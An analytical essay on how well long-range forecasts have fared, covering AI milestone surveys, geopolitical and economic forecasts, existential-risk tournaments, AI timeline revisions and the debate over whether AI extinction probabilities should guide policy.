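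The running forecast shows how suddenly a task can become feasible. Mukherjee (2026) recalls in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* that only six of the 21 robots in a 2025 Beijing race finished. In April 2026 a robot won the Beijing E-Town half-marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). At that pace it would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than anyone has run that distance.

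The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2026 AI solved the hardest problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad and helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians confirmed by computer in November. Systems this strong can almost certainly match the best students in the Putnam contest. Respondents expected AI to do this around 2050. The task about journal theorems is only partly complete, because it also requires AI to choose the theorems and work alone, but the forecast of about 2060 already looks decades too late.

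The game milestones may not have been late. Survey respondents forecast what a laboratory could do if it chose to, but the graders could see only what laboratories had done. A leading company may have been able to master *Angry Birds* but not wanted to spend a year on it.

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. To score their forecasts, he rounded them, mostly downwards, to 10%, 50% or 90%. AI had done six of the 24 tasks rounded to 10%, three of the seven rounded to 50%, and the one rounded to 90%, which gives a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who expected nine successes but didn't know which tasks they would be, and so gave every task a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The experts were right about the overall pace but barely better than this forecaster at picking the tasks, although the rounding probably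 worsened their score a little.

The first panel may also have been lucky about the pace. Grace ran the survey again in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents. Alexander, writing in 2023, counted nine tasks that AI had done earlier than this second panel expected. No task could have been late yet, because all the panel's median dates were still in the future. But the panel had given less than a 10% chance to such early dates for eight of the nine, and a calibrated panel would expect only about three surprises of that size among 32 tasks. It expected AI to do the poker task in 2027, though AI had already done it in 2019. ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey, caused five of the nine errors.

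Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if respondents had repeated the same number of years. In 2016, five to ten years happened to be about right for many tasks of medium difficulty. By 2022, AI was months away from doing some of those tasks and had already done others.

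Wording mattered even more for distant events. In 2016, some respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. Others answered a logically similar question about every occupation, and their answers implied 122 years, so many respondents probably had no settled view.

### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting, gives seven reasons why researchers can learn little from old forecasts. The most obvious is vague wording. One 1964 forecast was that "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" would exist by 2000. A chess computer might qualify, or perhaps no machine in 2000 would. Researchers can learn little from many other forecasts because statistics or baselines are missing.

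Few forecasters stated their confidence, so nobody can check their calibration. They also had little reason to be careful, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises ever checked the results. The studies rarely used random assignment or another design that could show why one method did better than another. His last reason is that the questions in old studies may differ too much from those people want to answer now.

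Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from for many of the same reasons. He was more hopeful about the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had recorded experts' probabilities for events up to 25 years ahead. Most of those forecasts would come due by 2022, and Open Philanthropy later helped fund the analysis.

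### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. In both years, the forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede.

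Fifteen of the forecasters specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in borders and secession. The table gives average Brier scores, with two baselines. One always predicts no change, and the other assigns every country a probability equal to the frequency of change that occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons:** specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
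| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| No change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Actual frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders:** specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| No change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Actual frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists had a clear advantage on nuclear weapons but none on borders. As the horizon lengthened, errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Border errors grew partly because 23% of the border questions had a change within 25 years, and events that common are harder to forecast than rare ones. Skill relative to the actual frequency, which adjusts for this, also fell between 10 and 25 years, from about 0.67 to 0.5 for nuclear specialists and from about 0.36 to 0.12 for border forecasts.

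The forecasts were well calibrated on both subjects. Across all horizons, stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about five percentage points. Good calibration was easier to achieve because about two-thirds of all the forecasts were zero and most of those were right. The nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters mainly because they could tell which countries were likely to test a weapon. Looking 25 years ahead, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that tested one and 9% to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

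The reasons one forecaster gave in 1997 show what the specialists knew. The forecaster worried about South Asia, believing nationalism there was stronger than any sanctions, and estimated that North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a nuclear bomb. In the Middle East, the forecaster thought several countries had the means to build one, but Israel and the United States were watching them. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year and North Korea did in 2006, while no country in the Middle East joined them.

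Only those three countries changed status. They supplied all five positive answers among the 42 nuclear questions, because two of them appeared in both years. Pakistan's tests followed directly from India's, so the specialists' advantage comes from about two independent events. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that this advantage was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), but they treated 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate observations, which makes the result look far more certain than it is.

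Forecasts of nuclear war have the same problem. In 1997, specialists gave an 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A single outcome can't show which probability was closer to the real risk.

Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether forecasts for different horizons fitted together. If a risk is constant and has probability f in each five-year period, the chance of at least one event in 25 years is

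P = 1 − (1 − f)⁵

At a constant rate, a 10% chance of a border change within five years becomes a 41% chance within 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than this, which Tetlock and colleagues attribute mainly to people staying too close to their first number. But actual borders also changed more slowly than a constant rate implies. Changes had occurred on 10% of the questions after five years and on only 23% after 25, perhaps because the most dangerous disputes reached a crisis first.

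Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions that favoured forecasters, on subjects where change is slow but does happen, and they describe the period as placid. In Tetlock's earlier and larger study, where most forecasts looked no more than five years ahead, experts had trouble beating simple baselines on changes in leaders, policy and economic indicators.

### Economic averages over 10, 25 and 50 years

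Economic records are long enough to test many forecasts with stated probabilities. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Lunsford and West (2024) used 136 data series of about 150 years each, from up to 18 countries. The series include growth in income per person, inflation and interest rates. Lunsford and West first used 48 years of data to produce each statistical model's 68% range for the average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years, then moved forward one year and repeated the test until the data ran out. A well-calibrated model's ranges should contain the outcome 68% of the time.

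The result depends on whether a series is stable or drifts. A stable series, such as economic growth, tends to return to its long-run average μ after a shock:

xₜ₊₁ = μ + ρ(xₜ − μ) + shock, with ρ between −1 and 1

A drifting series, such as an interest rate, has no level to return to. The simplest model of it is a random walk, in which every shock is permanent:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + shock

Suppose the yearly shocks have standard deviation s. If ρ is zero, good and bad years cancel out, and the average over h years has a standard deviation of s/√h. For a random walk, the standard deviation of the average is about s√(h/3). Extending the horizon from 10 years to 50 therefore cuts the uncertainty about the average by more than half if ρ is zero, but more than doubles it for a random walk.

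| Series and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable series, model that returns to an average | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Stable series, random walk | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Drifting series, random walk | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| Drifting series, model that treats years as independent | 13% | 9% | 4% |
| Drifting series, model that estimates the drift from the data | 56% | 39% | 33% |

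The figures are medians across the series. With a suitable model, the ranges were about right at 10 years and fairly good at 25, although results for individual series varied widely. For the middle half of the drifting series, the random walk's ranges contained between 39% and 84% of outcomes at 25 years.

Choosing the wrong model harmed forecasts much more than looking further ahead. A forecaster who treated the years of a drifting series as independent would have expected 68% of the 25-year ranges to contain the outcome, but 9% would have. The opposite mistake, using a random walk for a stable series, produced ranges that almost always contained the outcome but were too wide to be much use. At 25 years, they were typically 14 times as wide as those from the model with independent years.

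Lunsford and West used the whole record to classify the variables, which a forecaster in 1920 could not have done. The model in the last row of the table was closer to that forecaster's position, because it had to estimate from past data how much each series drifts. Its ranges were too narrow even at 10 years. On stable series it did well, and its ranges contained 73% of outcomes at 10 years and 67% at 25, so the main danger is mistaking a drifting series for a stable one. These models had at least 48 years of data, far more than exists for METR's time horizon.

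Lunsford and West conclude that no model is well calibrated at 50 years. That may be true, but the test is weak evidence for it because each series contains only about two 50-year periods that don't overlap. If the periods were independent, a perfectly calibrated 68% range would contain both outcomes 46% of the time, one 44% of the time and neither 10% of the time. Including more countries adds less evidence than their number suggests, because the world wars and the Depression affected most of them at once.

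### When distant questions look easier

On some forecasting websites, people seem to be more accurate when they forecast further ahead. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 predictions on PredictionBook, where amateurs record and score their own forecasts. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.162 for predictions that came due within a year and 0.140 for those that came due after more than five years.

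The likely explanation is that the distant questions are easier. Suppose that 40% of short-range questions resolve "yes" but only 10% of long-range ones do. A forecaster who knows only these two frequencies scores 0.24 on the first group and 0.09 on the second. She looks far better at long-range forecasting, although she can't tell which questions within either group are more likely to resolve "yes".

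A fairer comparison follows the same question over time. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous researcher niplav, did this for PredictionBook and Metaculus and found that forecasts generally became more accurate as the question's resolution approached. Across different questions, longer-range ones scored slightly better, but the relationship was very weak. This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, where a pattern within each group can disappear or reverse when groups of different difficulty are combined.

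The way these studies measure how far ahead a forecast was made probably adds to the effect. Both count the time from the forecast to the day the question was resolved. A question can resolve "yes" early but "no" only at its deadline, so the long-range group contains a disproportionate share of "no" outcomes, and forecasters who leaned towards "no" look accurate there.

Rethink Priorities found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at long range. For predictions made more than five years ahead, the best-fitting correction would turn a stated 80% into about 58%. Forecasters may expect too much change, but sorting questions by when they ended could also explain part of the gap. Only 1,369 of the predictions were made more than five years ahead, so the websites provide little evidence about horizons of ten years or more.

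### What the better records have in common

The most successful long-range forecasts concern things that change slowly and whose main causes forecasters could already see. In 1997 a specialist could see which countries had weapons programmes and who was trying to stop them. Projections of global warming, which did well over several decades, relied on the known effect of greenhouse gases. The economic models contained no information about causes, but they projected that growth rates would stay near their long-run average, as they had for decades.

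Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, even though borders also change slowly, and 25-year forecasts were only a little more accurate than using the actual frequency of changes as the forecast. Whether a region secedes may depend more on a particular war or the collapse of a government than on anything a specialist can observe 25 years earlier.

The forecasts of AI milestones had neither advantage. Progress was fast, and in 2016 few people could have known that systems trained to predict text would write essays and code before they could fold laundry. The respondents still predicted roughly how many tasks AI would be able to do within six or seven years, perhaps because errors on separate tasks partly cancelled out. Errors stop cancelling when one advance affects many tasks at once, as ChatGPT did.

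This explanation fits the results, but there are too few results to test it. They come from one study of nuclear weapons and borders, one hindcast of economic data and one AI survey that was first graded after less than seven years. Researchers also chose the political subjects because they expected them to be predictable. More evidence on AI forecasts should come soon. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to do 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years. That period ended in mid-2026, so a new grading could test whether AI could do about half of those 20 tasks by then. The LEAP panel's twenty-year forecasts of AI's effect on the United States can't be fully checked until the 2040s.

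## Whether short-run accuracy shows who is right about the long run

Until forecasts for the 2040s come due, a reader could trust whoever has been most accurate on questions that have already resolved. This is sensible only if people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. Researchers have strong evidence that people can be well calibrated over a few months, but little evidence that they can be over decades.

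### Calibration over a few months

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyses 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored the tournament and wrote its 344 questions about world events. One was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average. IARPA wanted hard questions, so it avoided events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely.

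On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were overconfident by about 2 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 3. Reviews of earlier studies, few of which involved forecasting, had found overconfidence of about 9 points.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training encouraged them to ask how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions and to watch for overconfidence.

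| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training more than halved overconfidence, mainly by making people less confident, and the effect lasted the whole forecasting year of about nine months. But forecasters still gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those outcomes happened. Extreme forecasts did worst when made soon after a question opened.

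Quick feedback may have contributed less to this good calibration than one would expect. Forecasters received updated scores whenever a question closed, and Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that this was important. But everyone received the scores, so the study had no comparison group without feedback. Calibration was good from the start, and people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than people with one. The clearer benefit of quick feedback was that it allowed the researchers to measure calibration.

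Overconfidence seems to be worse at long range. In Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, it averaged 12 points, and it exceeded 20 when experts made long-term forecasts in their own fields. It was about 3 for short-term forecasts outside their fields, much as in the tournament. These two sets of forecasts differed in expertise as well as horizon, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the horizon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AI forecasting, concludes that extending the tournament methods to long-range questions "remains an open problem".

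### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some of the 172 questions covered the next few years, and others the risk of catastrophe by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved.

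The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
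| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

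Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

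The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not tend to share one view of the long run. Similarly, in the 2025 AI Digest survey, people with short and long AI timelines were about equally accurate after a year.

### What 38 questions can show

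If each person's score measured skill exactly, the correlation measured among 169 participants would usually fall within about 0.15 of the true one. But a score from 38 questions also reflects luck. If lasting skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. The result therefore rules out a strong link between short-run skill and views about 2100, but a modest link remains possible. Any link is also harder to detect because the organisers recruited people for their accuracy or expertise, so skill varied less than it would in the general population.

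A more serious limit is that everyone forecast the same 38 outcomes from the same three years. Someone who generally expects little change will score well in a quiet period and will also tend to think catastrophe unlikely. If the period had been quieter, sceptics might have scored better than the others, and the correlation would have reflected the period as much as their judgement. Even a strong correlation would therefore have been hard to interpret.

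The AI questions alone do favour the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to 17 without the Olympiad question, which was about a date and could resolve this early only if AI succeeded. But the same improvement in language models underlies all of these results, and if they count as a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3.

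Later results point the same way. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to give superforecasters less weight on the pace of AI over the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence about who is right about how dangerous AI is, because people can agree about the pace and still disagree about what powerful AI would do.

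The next large group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030, but some will be informative only if the answer is surprising. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

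### Forecast dates that moved later and then earlier

Forecasters also show something about their confidence when they revise a forecast before its date arrives. The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its dates for full coding automation, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. His co-author Eli Lifland expected AI to surpass human coders in 2030. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Newspapers reported the delay, one under a headline about an expert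 who "delays timeline" for humanity's destruction. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors.

The dates then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the doubling time for METR's task time horizon from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years of human work to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so roughly a third of his revision came from a new judgement about how hard the goal was.

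In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They now relied mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers, because they were no longer sure what time horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation. They felt somewhat more confident because they had a better model and more evidence.

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision. They took METR's findings about Anthropic's faster progress to mean that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given that milestone only an even chance of arriving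 before 2029.

### Sound updating or overconfidence

A forecaster who never changed her dates would be ignoring evidence, so movement alone is no fault. But there is a limit to how much movement good calibration allows. Suppose she gives an event probability p and revises it until the question resolves. If she updates correctly, the squares of all her changes add up, on average, to

p(1 − p)

For a forecast that starts at 50%, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Going from 50% to 30%, back to 50%, then to 80% and 100% gives 0.21, which is normal even though it looks indecisive. Going from 50% to 20%, 70%, 30%, 80% and 100% gives 0.79. Someone whose forecasts regularly moved that much would be overreacting to news.

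If we assume that each of Lifland's forecasts gave automation the same chance in every future year, his medians imply roughly a 47% chance of full coding automation by the end of 2029 as of April 2025, 37% as of January 2026 and 46% as of April 2026. If his November median for the superhuman researcher was mid-2027, and full coding automation comes no later than that researcher, the chance is now about 95%. The squared changes in these probabilities add up to about 0.26, close to the 0.25 we should expect from a calibrated forecaster, and nearly all of that total comes from the last revision. The calculation covers only one event, and the 95% would be lower if he still thinks a long delay is possible.

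Part of the shift to later forecast dates in 2025 required no new evidence. If the yearly chance of an event is constant, the median date stays the same number of years ahead, so nine months without the event move the median nine months later. Lifland's median moved about a year and a half later in nine months, and about half of that could have come from the passage of time alone.

There is better evidence of overconfidence in the model behind the forecasts. In August, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. A calibrated model would make an error this large in no more than one in 25 such predictions, and this was the quantity that mattered most. Lifland and colleagues listed possible reasons for the error but reached no strong conclusion. Lifland had allowed for unknown mistakes in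 the model by making his own dates later than the model's, but the speedup in November was larger than the model had predicted.

Still, the outcome they mispredicted is itself an estimate based on METR's work, and outsiders can't easily check it. If that estimate is too high, the model was less wrong than it looks, and the new dates are too early.

Other forecasters changed their minds at similar times. Wiblin (2026) describes how expected dates for transformative AI became much earlier at the start of 2025 and then much later in the second half of the year, and asks whether this was only a change of mood. At least one forecaster had a clear reason to revise. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought progress in 2025 might be very fast, possibly reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. Progress was only about 50% faster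 than its historical rate. But when many forecasters react to the same few results, their agreement adds little to the evidence.

The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it is a projection. If companies or governments slow AI development, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would remain untested. This is because nobody can estimate the delay as well as climate scientists can estimate actual forcing.

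### Looking for questions that would change minds

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics to try to find such substitutes. The concerned group consisted of experts, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover.

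Over eight weeks, the participants read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. The two groups learned to summarise each other's arguments well but hardly converged. The concerned group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion caused only part of the concerned group's fall, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

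The best question for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Probability explains why the figure is so low. Before a question resolves, nobody can expect the answer to raise or lower her own estimate on average, because if she did, she should already have changed it. The institute gives the example of a concerned person whose estimate is 25% and who thinks an event is 20% likely. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, for an average of 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. If a sceptic also thinks the event is 20% likely, neither expects her own estimate to change on average, so neither expects the gap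 between them to change on average.

A question can therefore narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about the answer and at least one of them would change their long-run forecast because of it. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives the long-run outcome a 20% chance. She thinks a short-run event is 50% likely, and would move to 24% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. A sceptic who thinks the event is 10% likely expects her to end at 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 16, or 16.8%, which would close the gap by about 3 points. Few questions about the next several years divide people that much and would also change their long-run forecasts that much.

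The sceptics' estimates could hardly change. If a sceptic gives catastrophe a 0.12% chance and thinks a warning sign 10% likely, seeing the sign can raise her estimate to at most 1.2%, because 10% of anything higher would exceed her original 0.12%. Only a sign she thought very unlikely could raise her estimate much further.

The questions that worked best as cruxes also differed between the groups. Concerned participants mostly chose questions about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics chose questions about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability were not strong cruxes for either group. Most scored AI forecasts cover these subjects, so even a long and excellent record on benchmarks and revenue would leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

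The groups agreed on some long-range questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, sceptics gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Checking a forecast for 2030 can test the first assumption a little, but not the comparison with extinct animals.

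Resolving a single crux would close little of the gap between the groups, but resolving several might close more. The institute could not say how much more, because it had not asked participants how the answers would depend on one another. It also did not settle how much people should trust whichever group turns out to be right about 2030.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not act on numbers like these. They don't object to the forecasts as research. Their argument has five main premises:

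1. **Governments owe the public a justification.** A state that restricts people's freedom has to explain why, and a probability has no authority unless there is a sound method behind it.
2. **Past cases don't help.** Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened.
3. **No theory supplies the number.** Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones with physics. AI risk depends on technology and government, which nobody can model that way.
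4. **What remains is personal judgement, and it varies enormously.** In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by AI before 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave almost zero.
5. **Track records can't tell us whose judgement to trust.** Someone who is good at predicting elections has not shown any skill at predicting extinction. The forecasts also take too long to check, and ordinary scores hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small risks.

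The first premise is political, and a government could reject it and still accept the rest. The second and third fit the evidence from warming and nuclear weapons, where the successful forecasters could already see the main causes. But Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for purely physical systems is narrower than it may seem, because even a climate projection qualifies only if it assumes a given path of emissions. A reader commenting on the essay adds that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

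They support the last premise with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%, so she puts a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a hundred million questions to show that the other forecaster is better with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect this kind of exaggeration.

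That is true of ordinary tournaments, and IARPA avoided events with probabilities below 10%. But the numbers are so large because only 1% of the questions in the thought experiment are about rare events. A set of questions only about rare events would soon reveal the exaggeration. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her forecasts are probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. Collecting 300 such questions is feasible. Distinguishing a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take about 30,000 questions, which isn't feasible, and even then the skill might not carry over to AI.

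Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and some scoring rules penalise a forecaster infinitely for giving 0% to something that happens. A forecaster torn between 1% and one in a million gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is close to the higher figure. But the average is also the right number for deciding what to do about the risk, so this part of the effect isn't a bias.

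Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because they think someone who has predicted several milestones well has shown a skill that should carry over to later ones. But they worry about how the milestones are defined. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that number, but only because the question defines intelligence by exam performance, which they think is a poor guide to whether AI will replace workers.

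### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and previously for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that people forecast unique events whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor do so themselves when they recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers, and Hickman argued that stating probabilities makes such claims clearer and their authors accountable.

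She gave an example of two people who disagree about the risk from AI. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given this a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and moves only to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of ending at one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. This helps Hickman's case more than it hurts it, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the first person had only called the risk negligible.

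Hickman also finds it useful to follow how a group's forecast changes. Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some published commentary still argued that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. These forecasts were useful, but they don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept forecasts of geopolitical events. The question resolved within weeks, and there have been enough wars to give forecasters some guide.

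Her argument about accountability is partly right. She wrote that if someone is repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, we should be slower to believe their claim that AI is all hype. The 2022 tournament supports this for the pace of progress, which the experts predicted better than the superforecasters did. But it doesn't support using the same record to choose between a 3% and a 0.38% chance of extinction, because forecasters' accuracy had almost no relation to their views on risk.

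Hickman's strongest point is that a government can't avoid relying on uncertain forecasts by ignoring the numbers, because a decision not to restrict AI also relies on one. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reason to ask for more evidence from those who favor restrictions, but it doesn't make their opponents' forecast more reliable.
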